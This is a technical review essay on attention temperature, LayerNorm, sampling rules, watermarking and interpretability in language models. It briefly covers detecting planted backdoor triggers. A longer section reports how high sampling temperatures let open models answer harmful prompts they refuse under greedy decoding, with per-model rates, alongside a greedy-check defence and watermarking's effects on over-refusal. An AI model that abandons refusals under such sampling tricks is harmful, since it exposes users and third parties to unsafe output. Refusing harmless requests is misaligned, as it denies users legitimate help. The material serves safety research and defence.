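Tuning scales to increase confidence is also risky in image networks with LayerNorm. When the images were sorted by class, Tent raised the LayerNorm network's accuracy on motion blur from 34.0 to 58.2 percent, but lowered it on snow from 15.8 to 7.7 percent and on one type of noise from 6.7 to 1.4 percent. Language models have the same kind of scales, so tuning them to increase confidence could plausibly help on some texts and cause collapse on others, but these experiments didn't test that.

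Enlarging the scales would work differently in a language model. Batch normalization divides by stored constants at test time, so the next layer doesn't undo the growth. Five enlarged layers in a row can make the activations roughly $1.5^5$, or 7.6, times larger, ignoring shifts and shortcut connections. In a language model, the next LayerNorm would cancel any uniform growth. But if the queries and keys have no biases or normalization of their own, enlarging $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by a factor of 1.5 just before attention would make the attention logits 2.25 times larger, which would sharpen attention.

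*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) applies a similar probe directly to attention in text-to-image models. The method multiplies the output of selected attention layers by several factors and measures how much the model's response shifts each time. Responses to prompts with a planted trigger shift differently from responses to ordinary prompts, so the method flags any prompt whose pattern of shifts is far from those of a small set of clean examples.

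## What does changing the attention temperature do?

Lowering the attention temperature concentrates a head's attention on fewer tokens, and modest changes can have large effects because softmax is exponential. Suppose one relevant token has a logit of 5 and each of $n$ other tokens has a logit of 0. At attention temperature $\tau$, the relevant token's share of the attention is

$$a = \frac{e^{5/\tau}}{e^{5/\tau}+n}$$

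| Temperature | 1,000 other tokens | 10,000 other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 34% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 12.9% | 1.5% |
| 1.25 | 5.2% | 0.5% |

A longer text dilutes attention even when the query and the relevant token stay the same, so designers sharpen attention on long texts. Restoring the relevant token's share of attention to 12.9 percent among 10,000 other tokens takes a logit of 7.3, or a temperature of 0.68. If that temperature is fixed, it also applies to short texts, and among 1,000 other tokens it raises the share from 12.9 to 60 percent.

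Lowering the attention temperature shifts attention toward the token with the highest logit, whether or not that token is relevant. When a head has no relevant token to attend to, the highest logit usually belongs to the attention sink. Suppose the sink has a logit of 0 and 1,000 ordinary tokens have logits of −8. The ordinary tokens then share 25 percent of the attention. Multiplying every logit by 1.3 reduces their share to 3 percent, while a temperature of 1.25 raises it to 62 percent. Raising the temperature can therefore make a head retrieve irrelevant content when it would otherwise attend mostly to the sink.

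### YaRN's fixed sharpening

Besides slowing some RoPE rotations to stretch a model's context by a factor of $f$, YaRN multiplies every attention logit by

$$(0.1\ln f + 1)^2$$

The square arises because YaRN multiplies both queries and keys by $0.1\ln f + 1$. It does this by scaling up the rotation table, so the edit adds no computing time.

For a fourfold extension, the multiplier is about 1.30. In the example with 1,000 other tokens, it raises the relevant token's share from 12.9 percent to about 40 percent. With 4,000 other tokens, it raises the share from 3.6 percent to 14 percent, close to the 12.9 percent it had before the text grew.

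Peng and colleagues found the rule by trying different amounts of sharpening on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, without fine-tuning, and fitting a curve to the values that gave the lowest perplexity. For an eightfold extension, they checked 896 documents of 16,000 tokens, and the best value was mostly the same across documents and positions. But perplexity barely changes when a model gets worse at retrieval, so the best value for perplexity may not be the best for finding distant facts.

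They also tested YaRN's slower rotations without the sharpening, which isolates the sharpening's effect. At a factor of 16 and without fine-tuning, sharpening lowered LLaMA 7B's perplexity from over 10 to 3.45 on texts of 32,768 tokens. It also lowered perplexity from 6.04 to 4.61 at 2,048 tokens, the original training length, so extra length can't explain that improvement. A plausible explanation is that slowing the rotations itself blurs attention, and sharpening partly compensates.

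Fine-tuning removed most of this benefit:

| LLaMA 7B, factor of 16 | Original | Fine-tuned, no sharpening | Fine-tuned, sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, 2,048 tokens | 4.05 | 4.14 | 4.19 |
| Perplexity, 32,768 tokens | – | 2.81 | 2.77 |
| MMLU | 35.7 | 32.7 | 30.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 51.0 | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| HellaSwag | 77.8 | 76.6 | 77.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 34.3 | 33.4 | 35.1 |

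Once the other weights had adapted to the slower rotations, sharpening barely changed perplexity. The sharpened version scored a further 2.7 points lower on MMLU, nearly half of the total drop from the original. However, the averages across the four benchmarks were almost equal with and without sharpening, and each version was trained only once, so some of the MMLU difference may be chance.

Dynamic scaling also avoids sharpening attention on short texts, because their factor is $f=1$, which gives a multiplier of 1. With a constant factor of 4, a one-line question would get the same multiplier of 1.30 as a book.

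YaRN also uses the same multiplier for every head. But Wang and colleagues prove, for simplified cases, that on long texts, heads that look up a single fact need sharper attention, while heads that gather information from the whole text need to spread their attention widely.

Because these were base models, the comparison can't show whether sharpening changes refusals or instruction following.

### An optimal temperature for learning from examples

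Changing the temperature might also help when a model receives unfamiliar kinds of input. Demir and Doğan (2025) studied this in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*. In in-context learning, a model works out a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

Their theory covers a simple task. Each prompt contains $l$ points, and every point has $d$ input numbers. The answer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus some noise. The weights differ from prompt to prompt, and the model must predict the answer for the last point from the others. The main assumptions are:

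- The inputs, weights and noise all follow normal distributions.
- Both $l$ and $d$ are very large.
- The model has one attention layer and no feed-forward layers.
- A simpler function that is easier to analyse replaces softmax.

Under these assumptions, the expected squared error depends on the temperature as

$$E(\tau) = \frac{P}{\tau^2} - \frac{Q}{\tau} + R$$

where $P$, $Q$ and $R$ don't depend on $\tau$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best temperature, $\tau = 2P/Q$. For a model trained on inputs and weights with a variance of 1, this becomes approximately

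$$\tau_{\text{best}} \approx a + \frac{1}{l}\left(\frac{\nu}{b} + a\,d\right)$$

Here $a$ is the variance of the inputs at test time, $b$ is the variance of the task's weights, and $\nu$ is the variance of the noise.

With $d=50$, $l=100$ and very little noise, doubling the input variance raises the best temperature from 1.5 to 3. The formulas also give the error, shown here as a multiple of the error from always answering zero:

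| Input variance | Error at temperature 1 | Error at best temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.33 |

In this example, the right temperature fully cancels the shift. The simplified model's prediction is proportional to $1/\tau$, so when larger inputs make the prediction too large, a higher temperature shrinks it again. This rescales the prediction but doesn't improve the method of prediction. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, would be almost exact with this many examples. Adjusting the temperature also helps when nothing has shifted, so some of its benefit comes from correcting for a limited number of examples.

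Demir and Doğan then tested two real transformers. The first had the GPT-2 architecture but was trained only on regression tasks. When they tripled the variance of its inputs, its error rose sharply, and adjusting the temperature reduced the error.

The second was Llama 2 7B, which answered science questions after seeing several worked examples. Some examples had wrong but related answers, such as "tissues" instead of "cells" for the smallest unit of an organ. A temperature above the usual one increased the share of exactly correct answers, and the best temperature was higher when more of the examples were wrong. The researchers plot these gains but don't report their sizes as numbers.

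For Llama, the paper sets the temperature by a rule of thumb, making it proportional to the variance of the attention logits divided by their mean. It describes this rule and its results as preliminary. The rule doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, so an engineer would still have to tune it. The Llama test also used only one kind of task, so it doesn't show how the change would affect the model's other abilities.

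### When flattening attention doesn't help

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, got a more negative result on a similar task. They trained 12-layer transformers to predict values of a polynomial from noise-free examples. In the simplest case, straight lines, the inputs and the two coefficients were random numbers between −1 and 1. The models predicted such lines almost perfectly, but their error grew abruptly on lines with larger coefficients, where least squares remains exact.

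The researchers suspected attention. When they moved the query's input outside its training range, the gap between the two highest attention logits grew. At nine times the training range, first-layer heads effectively attended to fewer than two tokens on average. They therefore tried flattening attention, first in the finished model and then in a new model that had flatter attention throughout training. The table shows the mean squared error for straight lines:

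| Version | Coefficients up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.29 | 27.1 |
| Temperature 2 after training | 0.0002 | 0.06 | 4.20 | 30.0 |
| Temperature 5 after training | 0.01 | 0.12 | 4.90 | 32.0 |
| Almost uniform attention after training | 0.27 | 1.19 | 8.93 | 40.8 |
| Flatter attention during training | 0.000007 | 0.07 | 4.81 | 30.4 |

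For comparison, always answering zero would give an error of about 44 in the last column. Doubling the temperature after training made the error on familiar lines about 20 times larger and hardly helped on unfamiliar ones. The slight improvement for coefficients up to 5 is probably due to chance. The model trained with flatter attention was accurate on familiar lines, which is consistent with co-adaptation, but it also failed on unfamiliar ones.

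Sharp attention therefore wasn't the main cause of these errors. The final LayerNorm limits how large an answer the model can give, but a model trained without it had much the same problem. Building a standard regression formula into the network did work. When a transformer prepared the inputs and the formula fitted the answers, the error was only 0.08 for coefficients up to 10.

These results appear to contradict Demir and Doğan's because the two studies shifted different things. Demir and Doğan found large gains when the inputs shifted, whereas Naim and colleagues enlarged the coefficients, which correspond to the task's weights in the other study. If the noise is zero, the variance of those weights drops out of Demir and Doğan's formula, so their theory predicts that this shift requires no change in temperature.

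The negative result is also limited because Naim and colleagues saw attention become concentrated when the query's input shifted, but tested flattening when the coefficients shifted. They also didn't try any temperature between 1 and 2 after training. Flattening might still help with shifted inputs, as it did in Demir and Doğan's regression model. The safest conclusion is that changing the temperature can correct errors caused by the scale of the attention logits, and an engineer has to check that this scale is the problem.

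### Learned sharpening and sigmoid attention

The attention temperature can be learned during training instead of set by hand. Scalable softmax, or SSMax, multiplies the attention logits by $s\ln n$, where $n$ is the length of the text and $s$ is a number learned for each head. The logarithm is meant to offset dilution, because the logit needed to keep a token's share of attention constant grows with $\ln n$.

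A more drastic change replaces softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each logit into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared both designs and 17 other changes with an ordinary transformer. They trained each 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch on the same 23 billion tokens and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks.

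To judge which differences were real, they first measured a noise floor, the amount by which scores vary between models that differ only in their random seed. Three ordinary models scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53, which gives a mean of 48.29 and a standard deviation of 0.21. They then expressed every other model's score as a distance from the mean in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{\text{score} - 48.29}{0.21}$$

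A distance of more than 2 would usually count as significant. But with 19 changes to test, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one harmless change would look significant at the 5 percent level, so the researchers also applied a stricter threshold. One change capped attention logits at 50, a limit they almost never reached, and the model still scored 0.25 points above the mean, which shows why a noise floor is useful.

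| Design | Validation loss | Benchmark average | Distance from mean ($z$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 2.489 | 48.3 | 0 |
| SSMax | 2.563 | 42.1 | −29.9 |
| Sigmoid attention | 2.547 | 32.2 | −77.7 |

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, but even if the true standard deviation were six times larger, SSMax would still be about five standard deviations below the mean.

Zhao and colleagues' average scores show clear harm from both SSMax and sigmoid attention, but their breakdown by task is unreliable because it doesn't match those averages. They describe SSMax's losses as small and even, at 1.4 to 2.5 points on nearly every task, yet the average fell by 6.2 points. For sigmoid attention, they report that accuracy fell from 42 percent to nearly zero on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, and by 3 to 8 points on each of the other tasks. Those losses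 would lower the average by at most 10.8 points, but it fell by 16.1.

It is still plausible that the sigmoid models are particularly weak at LAMBADA, because the missing word often appears earlier in the passage and the model has to find it there. In the example at the start of this section, a sigmoid gives the relevant token a weight of 0.993 and each of the 1,000 others a weight of 0.5, before any scaling. The relevant token then supplies only 0.2 percent of the total, compared with 12.9 percent under softmax. The sigmoid models could reduce this problem by learning a bias that lowers all the logits, but the bias started at zero.

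Validation loss reflected little of the damage, rising by only 3.0 percent with SSMax and 2.4 percent with sigmoid attention. The researchers conclude that changes to attention can harm downstream tasks without much effect on loss.

Text length is another possible explanation. SSMax's multiplier depends on the text length $n$, and the sigmoid version divides its weights by $n$. Training and validation texts always had 1,024 tokens, while many benchmark questions are much shorter. If the program used the actual length of each question, a 100-token question would make SSMax's multiplier a third smaller and the sigmoid weights ten times larger than in training. This would produce the good loss and poor benchmark scores, but the paper doesn't test it.

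SSMax's attention may also have been far too sharp at the start of training. Its multiplier began at about 8.3. The paper says this matches ordinary attention, where the scaling factor is 0.125, because 1/8.3 is about 0.12. But ordinary attention multiplies the query–key product by 0.125, whereas SSMax, if the program followed this description, multiplied it by 8.3. Such sharp attention would also fit the failure at 3 billion parameters, where SSMax's gradients grew until training failed.

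The comparison is therefore good evidence against these versions of SSMax and sigmoid attention, and weaker evidence against learned temperatures in general. Every model was trained with its design from the start, so the comparison can't show the effect of adding SSMax to an already trained model.

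## Does changing how tokens are sampled change what a model will do?

Changing the sampling rule can change how often a model refuses harmful requests, whether it solves a maths problem and whether it gets stuck repeating itself. Sampling happens after the network computes its logits, so changing the rule doesn't alter the weights or the logits for a given text.

### Temperature, top-k, top-p and min-p

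Suppose a model is about to answer a harmful request and only two tokens are plausible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply. If the refusal token leads by 4 logits, its probability at sampling temperature $T$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4/T}}$$

The probability that the model starts to refuse is 98.2 percent at a temperature of 1 and 88.1 percent at a temperature of 2. Doubling the temperature therefore makes the model more than six times as likely to start complying. With greedy decoding, the model always refuses.

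A high temperature also makes thousands of nonsensical tokens more likely. To keep them out, engineers usually add a rule that discards unlikely tokens before the draw:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction $m$ of the top token's.

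*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker et al., 2024) introduced min-p. In one of its examples, the five most probable tokens have probabilities of 80, 7, 3, 2 and 1 percent. Top-p with $p=0.9$ keeps the first three. Min-p with $m=0.1$ sets the threshold at a tenth of the top token's probability, which is 8 percent here, and keeps only the first. If the top token had a probability of 10 percent, the threshold would drop to 1 percent and many more tokens could be kept.

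These rules can determine whether compliance is possible. In the two-token example at temperature 2, top-p with $p=0.8$ keeps only the refusal, because its 88.1 percent probability already exceeds the threshold. Min-p with $m=0.1$ keeps both tokens. Min-p keeps a token if its logit is within $T\ln(1/m)$ of the highest one. For $m=0.1$, that is 2.3 logits at temperature 1 and 4.6 at temperature 2, so raising the temperature makes it possible to sample the complying token again.

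### How many refusals survive a high temperature?

Earlier work had found that changing decoding settings can weaken refusals in openly released models. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in seven such models with up to 27 billion parameters. It used 2,650 prompts from three benchmarks, about half of which a model should refuse. Each model answered every prompt once with greedy decoding, then ten times with different random seeds at each of three temperatures. Three other models judged by majority vote whether each answer was a refusal.

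Averaged over models and benchmarks, 96.8 percent of the greedy refusals survived at temperature 1, 95.1 percent at 1.5 and 91.9 percent at 2. A user who can ask again needs only one success, however, so the researchers also counted the refused prompts that produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten draws:

| Model | Temperature 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
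| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

These shares are large, but smaller than the average loss would suggest. If every draw had the same independent 8.1 percent chance of losing a refusal, about 57 percent of prompts ($1-0.919^{10}$) would lose at least one refusal in ten draws.

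Part of the gap comes from how Howard and colleagues counted. Garbled answers count as lost refusals in the 91.9 percent figure but are left out of the table. When Qwen2.5 was sampled at temperature 2 on harmful prompts it had refused under greedy decoding, 6.2 percent of its answers were coherent non-refusals and 1.2 percent were garbled or unclear. Leaving out that 1.2 percent lowers the expected share of prompts from 54 to 47 percent, still far above the observed 25 percent.

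The rest of the gap must come from non-refusals clustering on certain prompts. If a quarter of the prompts had a 25 percent chance of a non-refusal in each draw and the others had no chance, about 6 percent of all answers would be non-refusals, and 24 percent of prompts would get at least one non-refusal across ten draws. Both figures are close to Qwen2.5's. The vulnerable prompts are probably those where refusal and compliance have similar logits.

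Counting only lost refusals also exaggerates the overall change, because sampling can turn greedy answers into refusals too. On 1,000 harmful prompts from the largest benchmark, the models' refusal rates fell by 1.2 to 9.6 points from greedy decoding to temperature 2. Qwen3.8 had the biggest drop, and the share of harmless requests it answered on one benchmark also fell, from 94.4 to 82.8 percent. Garbled text can explain at most 7.2 points of that fall, so the model must also have refused more harmless requests.

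The differences between models are hard to interpret because each used its own rule for discarding unlikely tokens. The Qwen and Gemma models kept their developers' default settings. Llama's default, top-p with $p=0.9$, made nearly every answer garbled at temperature 2, so the researchers gave it a rule that adapts to the model's confidence. Llama then failed to refuse requests and answered them coherently, which shows that a better sampling rule can expose a weakness that garbled text would have hidden.

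### The first few words of a refusal

A small random change at the start of an answer can determine whether the model refuses. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5 refused 91 of the 100 harmful prompts in one set, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". When Howard and colleagues sampled answers to the refused prompts at temperature 2, 57 percent began with the same four tokens as the greedy answer. Another 19 percent began with a different but recognizable refusal, and 24 percent did not match any known refusal opening.

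The study also tracked a feature in Qwen2.5's last layer that is active during refusals. Over the first four tokens, it was active 56 percent of the time in answers that repeated the greedy opening, but only 26 percent of the time in answers with a different refusal opening. So this internal sign of refusal weakened even when the wording still looked like a refusal. This correlation doesn't show that the weaker feature causes later compliance.

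Most answers that lost the standard opening were still refusals. This is what happened on all the harmful prompts that Qwen2.5 had refused greedily:

| Outcome | Temperature 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a standard opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
| Coherent non-refusal | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Garbled or unclear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

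A test that searches for stock phrases would therefore show a collapse in refusals, even though most of the change was in wording. The judging panel may instead count too many answers as refusals. In a check of 50 answers against human labels, people disagreed with 5 of the 25 that the panel had labeled refusals and none of the 25 it had labeled non-refusals, so the true number of lost refusals could be somewhat higher than the table suggests.

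### Do harmless answers become harmful?

Changing how tokens are sampled seldom changes what a model will do. When a model had answered a prompt harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.72 to 1.40 percent of its answers at temperature 2 were harmful, depending on the model. Most of the risk comes from prompts that the model would normally refuse.

A non-refusal isn't necessarily harmful. Howard and colleagues examined 31 prompts for which the greedy refusal begins like an offer of help. At temperature 2, 104 of 310 answers were coherent non-refusals, and 31 were harmful. Some of the refusals lost in the main results had been mistakes, because with greedy decoding, the model had refused a harmless request.

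### A greedy check before sampling

The remedy of Howard and colleagues uses the predictable openings of refusals:

1. The model starts a greedy answer.
2. After each token, a program checks whether the text could still be the start of a known refusal.
3. If it couldn't, the program discards the greedy text and samples a new answer at the high temperature.
4. If the text keeps matching a known refusal until the end, the user receives the greedy refusal.

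This raised the share of refusals under greedy decoding that persisted at temperature 2 from 91.9 to 98.3 percent. The share of refused prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten draws fell to between 1.5 and 11.9 percent. Most of the remaining failures began with wording that the program didn't recognize, such as a change of subject or an objection to the request.

The check added an average of one to three tokens to answers that were not refusals, and 2.2 to 4.3 percent to the typical waiting time. Writing a full greedy answer first would nearly double the wait. A faster version reads the residual stream at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model will refuse, and skips the check when the prediction is clear. It added at most 0.5 percent to the wait, but for six of the seven models that figure excludes the time needed for the prediction.

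The method also makes models less helpful, because it preserves mistaken refusals along with justified ones. The share of harmless requests that models answered was 0.2 to 8.1 points lower than with ordinary sampling at the same temperature. The method can't help when the model already answers a harmful request under greedy decoding.

### Repetition under greedy decoding

Always using greedy decoding would avoid random lapses in refusal, apart from small variations between runs, but it can trap a model in a loop. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes how repeated text in the context makes the same tokens more probable, with each repetition raising their probability further. Greedy decoding has no randomness to break this cycle, so the loop can continue until the output reaches its length limit.

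Reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer, can also repeat whole lines of thought. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) traces this to small errors in what the model has learned. Suppose a wrong path scores 0.1 logits higher than the right one each time the model returns to the same decision. Greedy decoding takes the wrong path every time. At temperature 1, the model takes it 52.5 percent of the time, and the chance of taking it ten times in a row is about 1 in 600. A higher temperature therefore breaks the loop, but the errors that caused it remain.

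For this reason, developers advise against greedy decoding for reasoning models. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), DeepSeek, the Qwen developers and OpenAI usually suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1. Some losses appeared at temperature 1 in the refusal experiments, but the newer Qwen and Gemma models had reasoning switched off, so the size of this trade-off in reasoning mode is unclear.

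A model can also learn when to avoid greedy decoding. *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (2024) trained a model to choose among five temperatures from 0 to 0.6 for each token as it continued Wikipedia text. The model chose a temperature above zero in about 94 percent of cases, which reduced repeated three-token sequences by 42 percent compared with greedy decoding. The absolute improvement was small because greedy decoding had a repetition rate of only 0.36 percent.

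### The dispute over min-p

High temperatures can destroy a model's abilities as well as weaken its refusals. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and report these percentages of correct answers:

| Rule | Temperature 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 84.9 | 81.5 | 75.2 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| Top-p, $p=0.9$ | 84.9 | 83.2 | 80.4 | 48.4 | 0.1 |
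| Min-p, $m=0.05$ | 84.9 | 83.3 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 32.2 |

Min-p clearly does the least damage at high temperatures, and it performs about as well as top-p at lower ones. The results for $m=0.1$ look better still, but three of them are identical to the last digit for two Llama models, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

The researchers concluded that min-p improves the quality and variety of text. In their main human study, 54 participants rated stories from one to ten, and on average they rated min-p's stories higher than top-p's. In another experiment with Mistral 7B, min-p gave a better balance between accuracy and variety on maths problems.

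*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalysed this evidence and rejected the broad conclusion. The first version of the human study left out the scores for plain temperature sampling, a third of the data. It also pooled all the settings, including top-p with $p=0.1$, which allows so little choice that participants rated the stories' variety at about 2 out of 10. When the reanalysis tested the more sensible settings separately, min-p was significantly better in only one of 12 comparisons after correcting for the number of tests.

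Schaeffer and colleagues also ran GSM8K on models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They tried the same number of settings for each sampling rule and compared the best scores. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other rules, and in a second run with a different prompt format, it did better on only 2 of 12 models. They measured only accuracy, so their results don't rule out that min-p could offer a better balance between accuracy and variety.

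In the revised paper, Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores and withdrew an inflated claim about how many software projects used min-p. They defended comparisons at fixed temperatures because users often choose a temperature first. They also ran a second human study, explaining that the software in the first had applied temperature after discarding tokens, which weakened the effect of min-p. They say the new study reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues disagree, because min-p outperformed other methods only in conditions where it scored lower than it did at lower temperatures.

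The critics are right that the evidence doesn't establish min-p as a general improvement. The first human study is especially weak because every participant read the same three stories for each setting, and three stories are little evidence about a sampling rule. But even the critics accept that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, and the benchmark results there are strong. Min-p is a reasonable choice for someone who needs a high temperature, but its availability isn't a reason to raise the temperature.

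A model that writes coherently at a high temperature may still write unsafe text. Nguyen and colleagues mention that high temperatures could weaken safety training, but say they know of no such cases. The later refusal experiments found many, though they used different rules for discarding tokens.

### Side-effects of watermarking

Some developers alter how a model chooses tokens so that a detector can later recognize the text as machine-written. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested two such methods in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*.

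The KGW method uses the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary pseudo-randomly into green and red tokens, then adds a fixed amount to every green token's logit. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 50 green ones. A count of 80 would be almost five standard deviations above that, which is strong evidence of a watermark.

The division does not depend on meaning, so it can make a refusal more or less likely. Suppose the method adds 2 logits to green tokens, and refusal leads by 4 as before. If only the complying token is green, the lead shrinks to 2 and refusal has a probability of 88.1 percent, the same as at temperature 2. If only the refusal token is green, the probability rises to 99.8 percent. These cases are equally likely, but the first lowers the probability of refusal more than the second raises it. Averaged over all possible divisions,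 the chance of complying nearly doubles, from 1.8 to 3.4 percent.

The Gumbel method replaces the random numbers used for sampling with numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding tokens. It doesn't change the logits, and averaged over all keys, every token keeps its original probability.

Verma and colleagues found that both methods changed behaviour, but in different directions for different models. In Phi-3-Mini, refusals of harmless requests rose by 14.2 percent under KGW and 43.5 percent under Gumbel, while unsafe answers fell. In Qwen2 7B, refusals of harmless requests fell by 7.0 and 9.1 percent, while unsafe answers rose by 1.2 and 3.9 percent. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B also became less safe, but their refusals of harmless requests barely changed. Truthfulness fell in all four models, more under KGW than under Gumbel.

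They attribute these shifts to an accidental match between the watermark and the tokens that matter for safety. Under KGW, for example, the words a model uses to refuse might tend to be red. This is plausible, but the Gumbel result needs a further explanation because that method preserves token probabilities on average.

The most likely explanation is that the average covers many keys, while a deployed model may use only one. Every answer in a chat begins after the same template text, so if the method looks back only a few tokens, a fixed key gives the same random numbers for the first token of every answer. Because the opening of an answer strongly affects whether the model refuses, an unlucky key could then push it towards refusing, or complying, across thousands of prompts. Repeating the tests with several keys would show whether the direction of the shift depends on the key.

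To repair the damage, the researchers generated two to four watermarked answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest for quality. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of two answers scores on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four scores 1.03 above it. In practice, two to four answers largely restored truthfulness and safety, and the watermark remained about as easy to detect. The Gumbel method needed an extra source of randomness because it otherwise gives the same answer every time, but adding this randomness removes the method's exact guarantee about probabilities.

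But the unmarked model had only one attempt at each answer, and it would probably have improved too with the same selection from two to four attempts. The remedy therefore compensates for the watermark's side-effects by generating extra answers, but the comparison doesn't show that it removes them.

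## Do simplified models give true explanations of the originals?

An exact explanation of a simplified model can still be wrong about the original. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small made one common method of explanation exact for the edited model. But the removal also changed how the model works, so some findings from the edited model don't hold for the original.

### Splitting an output into contributions

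Interpretability researchers often want to know how much each component of a network contributed to the network's final output. The residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, so if each logit were a fixed weighted sum of the stream's entries, it would split into one term per component. The final normalization prevents this because its divisor depends on all of the components' outputs.

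LayerNorm's scale $\gamma$, bias $\beta$ and mean subtraction can be folded into the neighbouring weights, which leaves only the division by $\sigma$. Many researchers then freeze the divisor by running the model once, recording $\sigma$ for each token and treating it as a constant in their analysis. The model with LayerNorm removed actually divides by a constant when it runs.

Direct logit attribution is the simplest method that relies on a frozen divisor. If $r$ is the final stream, $c$ is what one component added to it, and $u$ is the unembedding vector for some token, the method credits the component with

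$$\text{DLA}(c) = \frac{c\cdot u}{\sigma(r)}$$

The component's direct effect is the change in the logit when a researcher subtracts $c$ from the final stream and recalculates the divisor:

$$\text{DE}(c) = \frac{r\cdot u}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{(r-c)\cdot u}{\sigma(r-c)}$$

Suppose the stream has two entries and the logit is the first entry after normalization. For simplicity, let normalization divide the vector by its length. Component A writes (4, 0) and component B writes (4, 6), so the stream is (8, 6), its length is 10 and the logit is 0.8.

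| Component | Direct logit attribution | Logit without it | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

With the divisor frozen, both components get equal credit. But removing B raises the logit, because B's second entry made the stream longer and so shrank A's contribution. The frozen figures do have the advantage of adding up to the logit of 0.8, whereas the direct effects add up to only 0.05.

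### How large is the error?

Baroni and colleagues compared the two calculations for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using the logit of the correct next token in 1,000 text sequences. They expressed the average gap as a percentage of the average direct effect:

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.1% | 29.9–66.1% |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 57.9% | 38.5–74.5% |
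| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 0% | 0–0% |

The first two intervals overlap heavily, so ordinary fine-tuning may not have increased the error. The zero follows from algebra, because the two formulas are identical when $\sigma$ is constant. It confirms that direct logit attribution is exact for the edited model, but it isn't evidence that the edited model works like the original.

Small changes in the divisor can produce errors this large. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for what happens when a researcher replaces the output of a head in the last layer:

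$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DLA}$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the replacement, and $\Delta\text{DLA}$ is the change in the head's contribution at the old divisor. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and losing that contribution makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. With the divisor frozen, the predicted fall would be 0.5.

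Rushing and Nanda found that the divisor usually shrinks. They picked a head in Pythia-160M that shows the effect well and looked at the tokens where it contributed most. Replacing the head's output with output from unrelated text shrank the divisor on 91 percent of these tokens, and setting the output to zero shrank it on all of them. Across several models, the change in the divisor offset roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect. They treat this number as rough because they had to cap each measurement between 0 and 100 percent to get a usable average.

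Recalculating the divisor may not always give the better answer. Removing a head can produce a stream that the model would never produce on any text, and Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing LayerNorm during such experiments to limit the disturbance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reflects a similar concern by defining an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of interventions and the model was trained on the kind of altered states those interventions create. GPT-2 wasn't trained with heads missing, so by this definition even the direct effect is an imperfect standard.

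### Why didn't attribution patching improve?

Activation patching measures a component's importance. A researcher runs the model on two nearly identical prompts, such as one in which John gives Mary a drink and one in which Mary gives it to John. The researcher then copies one activation from the first run into the second and measures how much the output changes. Each component needs its own run, which takes a lot of compute in a large model.

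Attribution patching estimates all these effects from a single gradient. If $f$ is the output measure and $a$ and $a'$ are the activation before and after the patch, the estimate is

$$f(a')-f(a)\;\approx\;\nabla f(a)\cdot(a'-a)$$

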